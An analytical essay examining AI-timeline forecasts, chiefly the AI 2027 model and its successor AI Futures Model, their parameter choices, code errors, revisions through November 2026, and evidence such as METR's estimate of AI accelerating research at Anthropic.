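| | Halfway value |
|---|---|
| Intended | 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87 |
| In the code | √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06 |

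For past dates, the faulty version put AI's multiplier on research speed below 1, which would mean AI had once slowed research down. It also overstated how much AI would speed up research early in the forecast. Fixing the error moved the first method's median forecast nine months later.

After the fix, the accelerating curve matched METR's past time horizons much more closely, while the exponential curve fitted the earliest ones worse. The reply attributes the good fit largely to luck, since nobody had checked it before publication. The fit is therefore slightly better evidence than a tuned one would be. But the forecasters could see METR's whole trend when they chose the doubling time, so it isn't an out-of-sample test.

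Lifland remains unsure how much a hindcast should count. He believes in acceleration because of arguments about very capable AI, and that belief would hardly change if the past horizons had been different, so he felt that fitting the parameter to them was "a bit cheating". He still gives the fit some weight. His doubt is reasonable, but a hindcast can also reveal mistakes, and this one would have revealed a nine-month error.

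Other corrections changed the forecast more. Peter Johnson, another critic, prompted the May 2025 changes. The largest made each further gain in algorithms require more research effort, which pushed back the first method's median by 13 months. Lifland also made acceleration more likely to begin at longer horizons, which added five months. titotal thought this delayed acceleration was even harder to justify, because the recent speed-up could no longer be used as evidence for it. With every fix included, the median moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a Superhuman Coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. The project paid titotal and Johnson $500 each.

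### What readers saw and what the code did

The second method, "benchmarks and gaps", was less closely tied to data than its name suggests. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and concludes that AI will match the best human score in 2026. titotal did not find this fit in the simulation code. Each forecaster had instead entered a range of dates. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

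titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word and apologised, because a table in the write-up did list the ranges. The forecasters agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence saying that the fit had informed their dates but did not determine them.

The fit also depended on the forecasters' guess that scores would level off at around 2.0. They reported that changing this ceiling by 0.25 either way moved the date by only about half a year, but both alternatives are still above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, AI would never reach the target, and when titotal fitted the ceiling to the data, the curve levelled off almost immediately. The forecasters replied that people had already scored higher than that, so a ceiling based on what is achievable made more sense. They seem right, though this means the ceiling was another judgement.

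A more visible problem was the graph that the project published to explain the scenario's timing. It showed a curve running through METR's data points to a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, but the model's simulations had not produced that curve. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who had helped write the scenario, later shared versions of the graph with new AI models added and said that the results fitted the prediction. The graph's caption said that each doubling was 15% easier than the last, whereas the model used 10%. The original version also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

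According to the reply, Lifland had meant to plot a run from the model but ran out of time, so the team drew a simplified curve and tuned its shape to reach a Superhuman Coder at about the right time for the story. They later found that they had drawn the curve wrongly, because the code sped up the doublings of the horizon's logarithm instead of the doublings of the horizon itself.

The forecasters apologised, but thought titotal overrated the mistake. They said their curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model that reached the same date, so new results that only matched the curve would have been ahead of such a run. They may well be right, but readers who saw new models match the curve could not have known that it illustrated the story and did not test the model.

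### Six curves through the same points

titotal's broadest criticism was that METR's eleven data points could not support a model with so many parameters. One of titotal's own three-parameter curves fitted the points about as well as a refitted version of the accelerating curve. The accelerating curve reached infinity before 2030, while titotal's gave a horizon of a few months at that time. titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which points to trust, and endorsed none of them.

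| Assumption | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model, Jurkovic's medians | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| The 2024–25 pace continues | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

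The forecasters liked this exercise and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. In newer data, the leading models' 50% horizon is about a working week and their 80% horizon must be shorter. Jurkovic's threshold is around 250 hours, so the two fastest curves have failed. METR's long-run trend has proved too slow, and the horizon shows no sign of the levelling off that the last curve predicts. The middle two curves are still possible, and their dates for each threshold differ by two years.

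New data can also be ambiguous in the short run. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, its 80% horizon implied a doubling time of about seven months, counting from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. Counting from 1 April, when the forecasters published the model and the simulations began, the doubling time was about four months. The result therefore supported either the slow trend or the fast one, depending on the starting date.

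### The case for judged parameters

titotal wants a model to have a strong theoretical basis or a record of matching data before anyone makes decisions with it, and titotal had seen people make life decisions because of *AI 2027*. The better course, in titotal's view, is to choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty.

The forecasters answer that people can't avoid relying on some estimate. Law school, for example, has a large upfront cost and benefits spread over decades. Someone who ignores AI when deciding whether to go is in effect assuming that it will arrive late, while someone who avoids all such commitments is assuming that it may arrive soon. Since the data can't settle the question, the forecasters think a model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. They also recommend plans that hold up under uncertainty, but say these must include plans for short timelines.

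Publishing the model had the benefit they claim for it. Because the code and the reasons for each value were public, two outsiders could find errors that moved the median by more than two years, which nobody could have done with a bare statement that 2027 felt likely. This is a reason to write judgements down, but it does not make the resulting dates reliable. The original write-up had no prominent warning about how many of its inputs were guesses. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

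### Grading the scenario

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the first grades for the scenario's dated predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. For each prediction, they estimated how fast events were moving relative to the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They put the overall pace at about 0.65.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
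| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, against the model's own runs | 1 | 1.04 |
| 80% time horizon, against the published graph | 1 | 0.66 |

The scenario was most clearly wrong about the programming test, where it predicted a 13-point rise from 72% and the score rose by 2.5 points. The two time-horizon figures differ because of the faulty graph, with the same measurements on schedule against one curve and a third too slow against the other. The comparison with the model's own runs also favors the model, because it uses a typical run among those that reach a Superhuman Coder in March 2027, and most runs reached it later.

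The 65% figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* explains that 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first so that compute would not dominate the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Their choice is sensible if the aim is to track what AI can do, and it gave them the less flattering result.

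By July 2026, a preliminary look at newer data had raised the estimate to 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave a range of 70–90%, but the forecasters had changed how they graded the predictions. They removed the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the miss on SWE-bench Verified, and the late-2025 compute predictions. They left the computing budget of China's leading company ungraded for lack of data. They also estimated the actual research speed-up separately for public models and for models inside companies. Previously, they had compared a single estimate with the scenario's figures for both.

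Dropping old predictions makes sense for judging where things stand now, but then the rise from 65% to 70–90% can't all be evidence of faster progress. The update also reports wrong predictions that an average can't reflect. In the scenario, by mid-2026 China had merged its AI projects and made acquiring compute a priority, and the leading American company had secured itself against criminal hackers and insiders. The forecasters saw no sign of these changes in China and judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached that level of security. Their largest numerical error was in how much attention the public would give AI.

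AI had also sped up research much less than the scenario projected. In the scenario, AI makes algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast by early 2026. METR's study of programmers measured a coding uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, and the effect on overall progress would be smaller still, since coding is only part of research. The AI Futures Project says its starting estimate was too high because it was made before METR published an earlier study, which found that AI tools slowed programmers down. Its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

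It is unclear how far this puts reality behind the scenario, because METR considers its measurement too low and Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure. If METR is right that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026, mostly because of AI, at least one company has now passed the scenario's figure of a 1.5x speedup in early 2026.

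## The AI Futures Model, December 2025 to November 2026

In December 2025, eight months after *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project replaced its timelines forecast with a larger simulation called the AI Futures Model. The new model's forecast for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old one's. The forecasters revised the model in April, August and November 2026, and each time their dates moved earlier. By November they expected AI that could replace a company's best researchers to arrive in 2027, much as their original scenario had described.

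New data explain only part of this movement. The forecasters also changed parameter values, rebuilt parts of the model and, in August, changed the question they were answering.

### How the model works

The model simulates an AI company that uses its own AI systems for research. As effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of the company's coding. Faster coding means more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, which raise effective compute again.

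The forecasters divide this process into three stages. The first ends with the Automated Coder. In the original version, they extended METR's time-horizon trend to the horizon they thought full coding automation would need, then converted that horizon into a level of effective compute. The second stage ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher and depends on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the third stage, AI does all the research. The simulation continues to Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and then to superintelligence.

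Algorithms improve according to the equation

rate of change of S = research effort × S^(1 − β)

S is software efficiency, and research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a company whose algorithms have become four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving them at the same percentage rate.

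Experiments need computing power as well as programmers, so even unlimited coding labour gives only limited progress. In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile is 3.7 times as valuable as a median one, and AI moves up this scale as effective compute grows. Progress can keep accelerating in the last stage if research taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. With Lifland's original values, improving taste was enough to cause this in 38% of simulations. In the median case, if only taste were improving, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before.

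### Measured and guessed parameters

The model's 33 parameters are hard to sort into measured values and guesses, because the forecasters usually had to interpret the data before using it.

| Parameter | Early value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months | METR's data, plus a judgement about which years matter |
| Horizon an Automated Coder needs | 3 years (Kokotajlo) | Guess |
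| Change in each successive doubling | 8% shorter (Lifland) | Judgement |
| Speed at which AI's research taste improves | Varies by forecaster | How quickly AI passed through the human range on other tasks |
| Research speed with unlimited coding labour, compared with today | 2 to 201 times (90% range) | Guesses about a hypothetical company |

The change in difficulty between successive doublings has the largest effect. In a February 2026 METR note, Thomas Kwa found that it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The 2049 date assumes plain exponential growth, in which doublings do not get easier.

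The parameter does not always matter that much. With Kokotajlo's values for everything else, switching to exponential growth delayed the Automated Coder by five years, from 2029 to 2034. Shortening the current doubling time to four months as well brought the date back to 2030. A single sensitivity figure can therefore mislead, because it depends on the values of the other parameters. Acceleration brings the date forward more when the required horizon is longer and the doublings are slower.

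The value is also hard to estimate from past data. METR's trend had steepened since 2024, as one would expect if doublings were getting easier. But in December 2025 Kokotajlo was inclined to doubt that explanation, because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too and companies had just begun to use far more compute for reinforcement learning. He thought they would soon be unable to increase it much further and that growth would slow towards its long-run rate. It had not done so by November 2026, when METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months.

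### Kwa's eight-parameter version

Kwa thought the time horizon was too poorly defined to fix such an influential parameter, so he built a model without it. He also dropped research taste as a separate skill. His model has two equations:

rate of change of S = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v × (log(C × S) − log E)))

L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. α and ζ set how much extra labour and compute help research. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation spreads as effective compute grows.

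The term L / (1 − f) comes from assuming that people work only on what AI can't do. When AI can do half the tasks, people work on the other half, which has the same effect as doubling the workforce. At 90% automation the multiplier is 10, and at 99% it is 100. The automated share, f, approaches 100% without reaching it.

Kwa set f at 25–50% in January 2026 and assumed that software efficiency improves fivefold a year. In the model, human labour doubles annually until 2029 and then grows by 10% a year, while compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly afterwards. The note gives both "late 2032" and "mid-2032" as the date when the median simulation passes 99% automation.

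The results depend most on β and v. Kwa gave 1/v a range of 1.5 to 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% automation requires effective compute to grow by a factor of e^(4.6/v), which is about 1,000 if 1/v is 1.5 and 240 million if it is 4.2. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year (2.6 times 5), that would take 2.7 years in the first case and 7.5 years in the second.

Kwa chose conservative assumptions and concluded that the larger model's results are fairly robust to simplification. The agreement between the two models is some evidence that those results don't depend on the larger model's elaborate treatment of research taste. It is only a weak check on the parameter values, because Kwa took his ranges from other timelines models and from asking people, and spent about 15 hours on the whole project.

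He wanted to run a hindcast, as climate modellers do when they compare their simulations with a century of warming, but thought it was probably infeasible. The main effect in the model is AI automating AI research, and there was hardly any of that before 2025.

In a later exchange with the AI Futures Project, Kwa suggested a rough substitute. If uplift was at most 1.25x at the start of 2025 and 1.6x a year later, his formula implies that automation rose from 20% to 37.5%, which is too fast for the latest dates to be plausible. The project replied that nobody knew the uplift well enough, or what curve it followed. Two uncertain points and an assumed curve could at best rule out extreme settings.

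### Why the first version was later than *AI 2027*

The December 2025 model differed so much from the previous one that the forecasters had to work out why its dates were later. They ran both models with every parameter set to Lifland's median. In the old model, a Superhuman Coder arrived in January 2027 with accelerating growth or September 2028 with exponential growth, and in the new model it arrived in December 2031. Their breakdown of the difference starts from the January 2027 result.

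| Change | Delay, in years | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon grew more slowly than expected | 0.6 | New data |
| Other parameter estimates | 0.4 | Changed parameters |
| Slower projected growth in compute and staff | 1 | Changed inputs |
| AI speeds up research less before coding is fully automated | 2 | Changed structure |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 | Changed structure |

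New data account for about seven months of the five years. The data were also mixed, because Claude Opus 4.5 had just done well on the 50% horizon, which this comparison left out.

Most of the delay came from fixing the model's treatment of AI research. The old model implicitly assumed that software progress never gets harder, so AI that doubled research speed would double the pace of improvement forever. It also overstated AI's effect at intermediate levels of ability, partly because of the interpolation bug that titotal's criticism had exposed. These corrections were sensible, but they also made the model less likely to predict a large speed-up in 2026.

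### April: a faster trend and a lower threshold

The next revision did not change the model's structure. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters switched to version 1.1 of METR's tasks and added Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. They then shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

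A plain exponential shows roughly how much each change contributed. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a year of work is 2,000 hours. Reaching three years takes 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 at Kokotajlo's new one, a difference of 19 months. Lowering the requirement to one year reduces the time to 44 months, a further difference of six. The total shift in the full model was smaller, about a year and a half, because its later doublings were already short.

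Opus 4.6 affected the forecast twice, through METR's trend and through Kokotajlo's threshold. This isn't necessarily double counting, since usefulness in real programming is different evidence from a test score. But it is easy to count the same evidence twice. If a model scores higher than expected because METR's tasks suit it, the score steepens the trend and may also make the model seem closer to replacing programmers.

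### August: uplift and revenue

By August the forecasters shared Kwa's dissatisfaction with the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It adds two other ways to set the effective compute required, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue.

The full uplift method uses today's uplift and its current growth rate to set the model's automation curve. The forecasters then find the point on that curve where AI can do all the coding. The revenue method relates a company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index was rising by about 15 points a year, so revenue was growing about tenfold a year. The forecasters expected this to slow, so they assumed five- to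 sevenfold growth a year. They then guessed how much revenue the leading company would have when coding became fully automatic.

The group also made smaller changes. The model now included the time needed to train new systems before improved algorithms could take effect, which made very fast progress after the Automated Coder less likely. The forecasts also no longer accounted for governments or companies deliberately slowing development. The August dates are therefore not strictly comparable with earlier ones, although the group says some of its forecasters had already been ignoring slowdowns.

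In Kokotajlo's simplified version of the uplift method, uplift minus one doubles every five months, and uplift reaches the threshold after 4.25 doublings, in May 2028. Each extra month in the doubling time delays that date by 4.25 months. Halving today's value of uplift minus one, or doubling the threshold minus one, adds one more doubling, which takes five months.

Changing one input at a time gave waits of 13 to 44 months, but the inputs can also be wrong together.

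| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Threshold | Months | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x (Kokotajlo) | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 2 months, from the same surveys | 20x | 5 | January 2027 |
| 4x (Anthropic's staff) | 3.5 months, corrected for an unusually strong model | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 1.7x (Ryan Greenblatt, for all research labour) | 5 months | 20x | 24 | August 2028 |
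| 1.2x (top of METR's measured range) | 5 months | 32x (full model) | 36 | August 2029 |

Kokotajlo rejected the level of uplift reported in the surveys but still used them as evidence of its growth. The two positions can be consistent if staff exaggerated by a constant factor. Uplift minus one rose twelvefold in the surveys, from 0.25 to 3. If staff always reported three times the true gain, the true gain would also have risen twelvefold, from about 0.08 to 1, and today's uplift would be 2x, as he estimated. But the surveys would then not support a doubling time as long as five months. As he recognised, his argument fails if staff exaggerated more as their enthusiasm grew.

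It is unclear what the staff were estimating. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that Anthropic published almost nothing about the question it asked. The post distinguishes between making every employee four times as fast and having four times as many employees. Having more employees is worth much less because people get in one another's way. In the original AI Futures Model, a fourfold increase in coders was worth only about a twofold increase in speed. The post guesses that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast overall and 1.75 times as fast at research engineering.

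### How independent the methods were

With Kokotajlo's inputs, the time horizon, uplift and revenue methods all gave similar dates. This struck him because he had guessed the parameters without working out what they implied. The group called the agreement "a somewhat encouraging sign" and felt somewhat more confident in its forecasts.

Not looking at the results guards against choosing a number to get a particular date, but it doesn't make the three methods independent. They all use the same simulation, with the same projections of compute and the same assumptions about how AI speeds up research. Each also needs a threshold for a milestone nobody has seen, and one person guessed all three thresholds. Someone who feels that AI is about two years from automating coding will tend to find a one-year horizon, a 20x uplift and a fairly modest revenue about right, without doing any arithmetic. The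 safeguard against deliberate adjustment was also weaker for Lifland, who had seen the simplified uplift model's results before setting his own uplift parameters.

The other forecasters, Lifland and Brendan Halstead (who joined the forecast in August), used the same methods, and their dates show how much room those methods left for judgement.

| Automated Coder by | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
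|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These are their final views, after adjustments for unknown errors, so not all of the difference comes from the methods. But the medians span more than two years, much more than the gap between Kokotajlo's three methods. Kokotajlo found further support in the grading of *AI 2027*, where a pace of 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027 and a pace of 60% implied early 2028. But that scenario was largely based on his own expectations, so this is also partly a comparison between his own views.

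### A speed-up the model had not expected

Less than three months later, METR published its assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

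Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. Taking 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives a similar figure, 2^0.8, or 1.74. Even the most aggressive version of their August model, with Kokotajlo's parameters, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They calculate that the speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

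The size of the surprise depends on METR's central estimate. With the same 80% share, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times the old pace implies an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2x to 2.4x. The lower figure would have surprised few people. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR's public measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of improvement, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' real ability, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.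 Without Anthropic's unreleased models, someone could see the scores as a single jump, at the model called Mythos, with no lasting change in pace.

METR had other evidence that it found more informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement, especially on the 80%, because the benchmark scores show how fast the models improved but not why. METR's access and its willingness to publish a wide range are still reasons to take the estimate seriously.

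### From overall progress to labour

A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress means a much larger speed-up in research labour, because compute also drives progress. Redwood Research had proposed the following formula:

overall speed-up = 2/3 × (labour speed-up)^0.55 + 1/3

The final third is progress from larger training runs, and faster researchers don't speed it up. An overall speed-up of 1.7x then requires researchers to work about 3.7 times as fast. The post also describes exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 as somewhat plausible. Researchers would have to work 2.8 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7, and 11 times as fast with 0.3.

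In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates a labour speed-up of about 10x. Cotra, who now works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, started from a doubling of overall progress and used an exponent of one half, which gave roughly 4x to 9x. She raised this because faster progress also uses up the easy improvements faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the pace. Her estimate is close to the 12x that Anthropic's staff informally reported, though nobody has shown that their answers are more reliable than those in the earlier surveys.

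The exponent has a large effect on the date. If we use labour speed-up as a stand-in for coding uplift and keep Kokotajlo's five-month doubling time and 20x threshold, the wait from November 2026 to the threshold is 17 months at 2.8x, 14 months at 3.7x and under five months at 11x. The stand-in is imperfect, since AI probably helps more with coding than with other research. But all three waits start from the same observed pace of progress and differ only in the exponent, which nobody has measured well.

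### Filtering the simulations

In response, the AI Futures Project left its model's equations and parameter ranges unchanged, ran many simulations, and kept only those that matched METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress. This is similar to history matching in climate science, but it used a single recent estimate instead of a set of observations.

The median retained simulation reached the Superhuman AI Researcher in February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026 moved the median later, because it removed the simulations in which AI's contribution had grown fastest. Lifland and colleagues compared the filtered result with several simpler extrapolations.

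| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Filtered model, 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-up gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Anthropic's figures for how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Staff reports of labour uplift, extended exponentially | Mid-2028 |

All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development by a lot. They give a 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of the Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The forecasters name METR's report as the biggest reason for the change.

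Filtering is a reasonable first response to a surprise, but fewer than 4% of the simulations in the most aggressive version had reached 1.7x. The retained runs therefore came from the extremes of the parameter ranges, which deserved the least trust because the forecasters had chosen them by judgement and had little reason to refine them. A result that unlikely can also mean that the equations are wrong, which filtering can't correct. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in both the parameters and the structure but reached no firm conclusion. One possible cause is the December 2025 decision to give AI much less influence on research before it can do all the coding.

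Filtering for exactly 1.7x also treats an uncertain estimate as a fact. In an invented example, a model gives a 60% chance that the true speed-up was 1.1x, 36% that it was 1.3x and 4% that it was 1.7x, and the probability of METR reporting its estimate is 5%, 20% and 50% in those three cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance of 1.7x rises from 4% to 16%, and 1.3x remains the most likely value. If the model's ranges were too narrow and it should have given 55%, 30% and 15% instead, the chance of 1.7x rises to 46%. The result therefore depends heavily on how much one trusts METR's estimate and the old model.

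Another check is to compare the retained simulations with the present. In the median simulation, AI's research taste matched a median researcher's by September 2026. The evidence for this is mixed. Halstead cited preliminary tests in August in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But in METR's November tests, models failed to design a useful AI evaluation.

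The forecasters selected the filtered model to match METR's speed-up, so the match is not evidence for the model. Its February date will provide a real test in two months.

### Other explanations for the faster pace

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that people have changed their forecasts too quickly. He had at first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration in progress, but Tadepalli thinks an increase in the compute companies use for experiments probably explains part of it.

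In Redwood Research's formula, algorithmic progress depends on labour to the power of 0.55 and experiment compute to the power of 0.45. Algorithms would improve twice as fast if AI made researchers 3.5 times as productive, if experiment compute were 4.7 times its usual level, or if both doubled. The benchmark scores would be the same in each case, so the cause is not identifiable from them. The forecasts would differ, because AI labour can grow with every new model while compute depends on chips and money. METR's 80% figure is a judgement about this division between labour and compute, and Anthropic redacted the reasons for it.

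Tadepalli's other objection concerns the step from AI that can do AI research to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything. In the AI Futures Model, this step is one more milestone on the same path. Sceptics expect it to take much longer, because AI would need data from fields outside AI research. METR's report has no bearing on that dispute, so it supports the forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher more than it supports the 35–65% chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

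Davidson separates the feedback loop into three links: better AI adds research labour, more labour increases research effort, and more effort improves AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to strengthen at least one of them. Davidson mostly strengthens the link from better AI to more labour. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should conclude instead that research effort has yielded more than expected, for example through reinforcement learning. Either change would make the model fit 2026 better, but they imply different things about how soon AI can do all the research and how fast progress would be afterwards.

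METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

### Google DeepMind's account

In October, Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had found no significant speed-up in its own research, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company's internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

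Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, sounded more positive in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reported that he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. Conditions may have changed within weeks, or the help he described may have mattered to particular models without changing the overall trend. He gave no speed-up figure to compare with METR's.

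The October report and METR's assessment could both be right. Anthropic may be further ahead in automating its research, which is consistent with METR's lower estimate of 1.4x for all developers together. METR's work deserves more weight as evidence about Anthropic, because METR was an outside organisation with unusual access, while Google DeepMind was assessing itself. It is much weaker evidence about the industry, and the November forecasts rely heavily on data from Anthropic.

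## What the AI models have in common and where the climate comparison fails

The November 2026 forecasts depend heavily on data from one company. The other AI forecasts also rest on narrow evidence, as the table shows.

| Forecast | Free parameters | Most influential parameter | History behind it | Hindcast | Later data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's growth model, 2020 | 4 | How growth changes with the size of the economy; statistical fit | World output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | Yes, 14 predictions from earlier data | Too fast: no sign yet of the 7% growth it implied |
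| Biological anchors, 2020, and Davidson's model, 2023 | At least 22 in Cotra's report | Rate of algorithmic progress; one study, then slowed by judgement | Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | None known | Too slow: effective compute grew about three times as fast as assumed |
| METR's trend, March 2025 | 2 | Doubling time; statistical fit | AI models, 2019–2025 | None known | Too slow: the doubling time fell from 7 months to 3.6 |
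| *AI 2027* timelines model, April 2025 | At least 15 | Shortening of each doubling; judgement | METR's trend | Only after publication, by a critic | Scenario somewhat too fast: events moved at 70–90% of its pace |
| AI Futures Model, from December 2025 | 33 | Shortening of each doubling, later the growth of coding uplift; judgement | METR's trend, then staff surveys and revenue | None known | Too slow: the August 2026 version gave the speed-up seen by November less than a 4% chance |

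The parameter counts for Cotra's report and *AI 2027* are minimums. The 22 for Cotra's report are a weight, a median and a halving time for each of six anchors, plus four numbers for spending and hardware. The 15 for *AI 2027* are the eight inputs to its first method and the seven gaps in its second.

### One or two numbers decide most of the date

Every parameter in the third column is either a growth rate or controls how a growth rate changes, so errors in its value matter more the further away the date is. Only Roodman and METR estimated theirs by statistical fit. Three of the five forecasts also depend on a parameter for acceleration, which is harder to estimate from a short record than a steady growth rate is.

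The decisive parameter is harder to identify in advance. In 2020, the anchors looked like the most uncertain part of Cotra's report, since their medians ran from 10^28 to 10^41 operations, a range equivalent to about 23 years at the growth rate she and Davidson assumed. But the forecast gave no range for algorithmic progress, which turned out to matter more. Cotra did discuss which parameters mattered and gave readers a tool for changing them, but a sensitivity analysis tests only the ranges that someone thinks to try. Astral Codex Ten points out that her forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.

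A critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model argued in an online discussion that two of its assumptions almost completely determined the result: that each doubling of the time horizon took less time than the last, and that AI sped up research. The critic said the forecasters were double counting, because they used the recent steepening of METR's trend to support the shorter doublings when AI's help with research would already explain it. Lifland replied that these were separate mechanisms and that both belonged in the model.

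Lifland is right that a model can have two causes of acceleration, but their combined effect has to match the acceleration in the data. If progress has become twice as fast and AI's help explains a factor of 1.1, everything else can explain only a factor of about 1.8.

### Revisions and errors

Corrections to the AI Futures Project's model mostly moved its forecast dates later, while new evidence mostly moved them earlier. The forecasters are now back at 2027, but this does not show that their first model was right, because it reached that date partly through programming and modelling errors.

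The older forecasts do not follow this pattern. New data moved Roodman's date later, while Cotra moved hers earlier mostly after thinking further. Measured growth explains only about half the shift in Crox's update of Davidson's model. The size of a revision is therefore a poor guide to how much the world has changed.

Forecasts of AI capabilities have erred in both directions, but they have more often been too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Most forecasters on one panel expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. In a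 December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one in September 2026.

These errors had a common cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, and everyone who had given weight to the old one was wrong in the same direction. Forecasters who now move all their dates earlier because past forecasts were too slow may correct the same error twice, since recent trends already include the faster progress.

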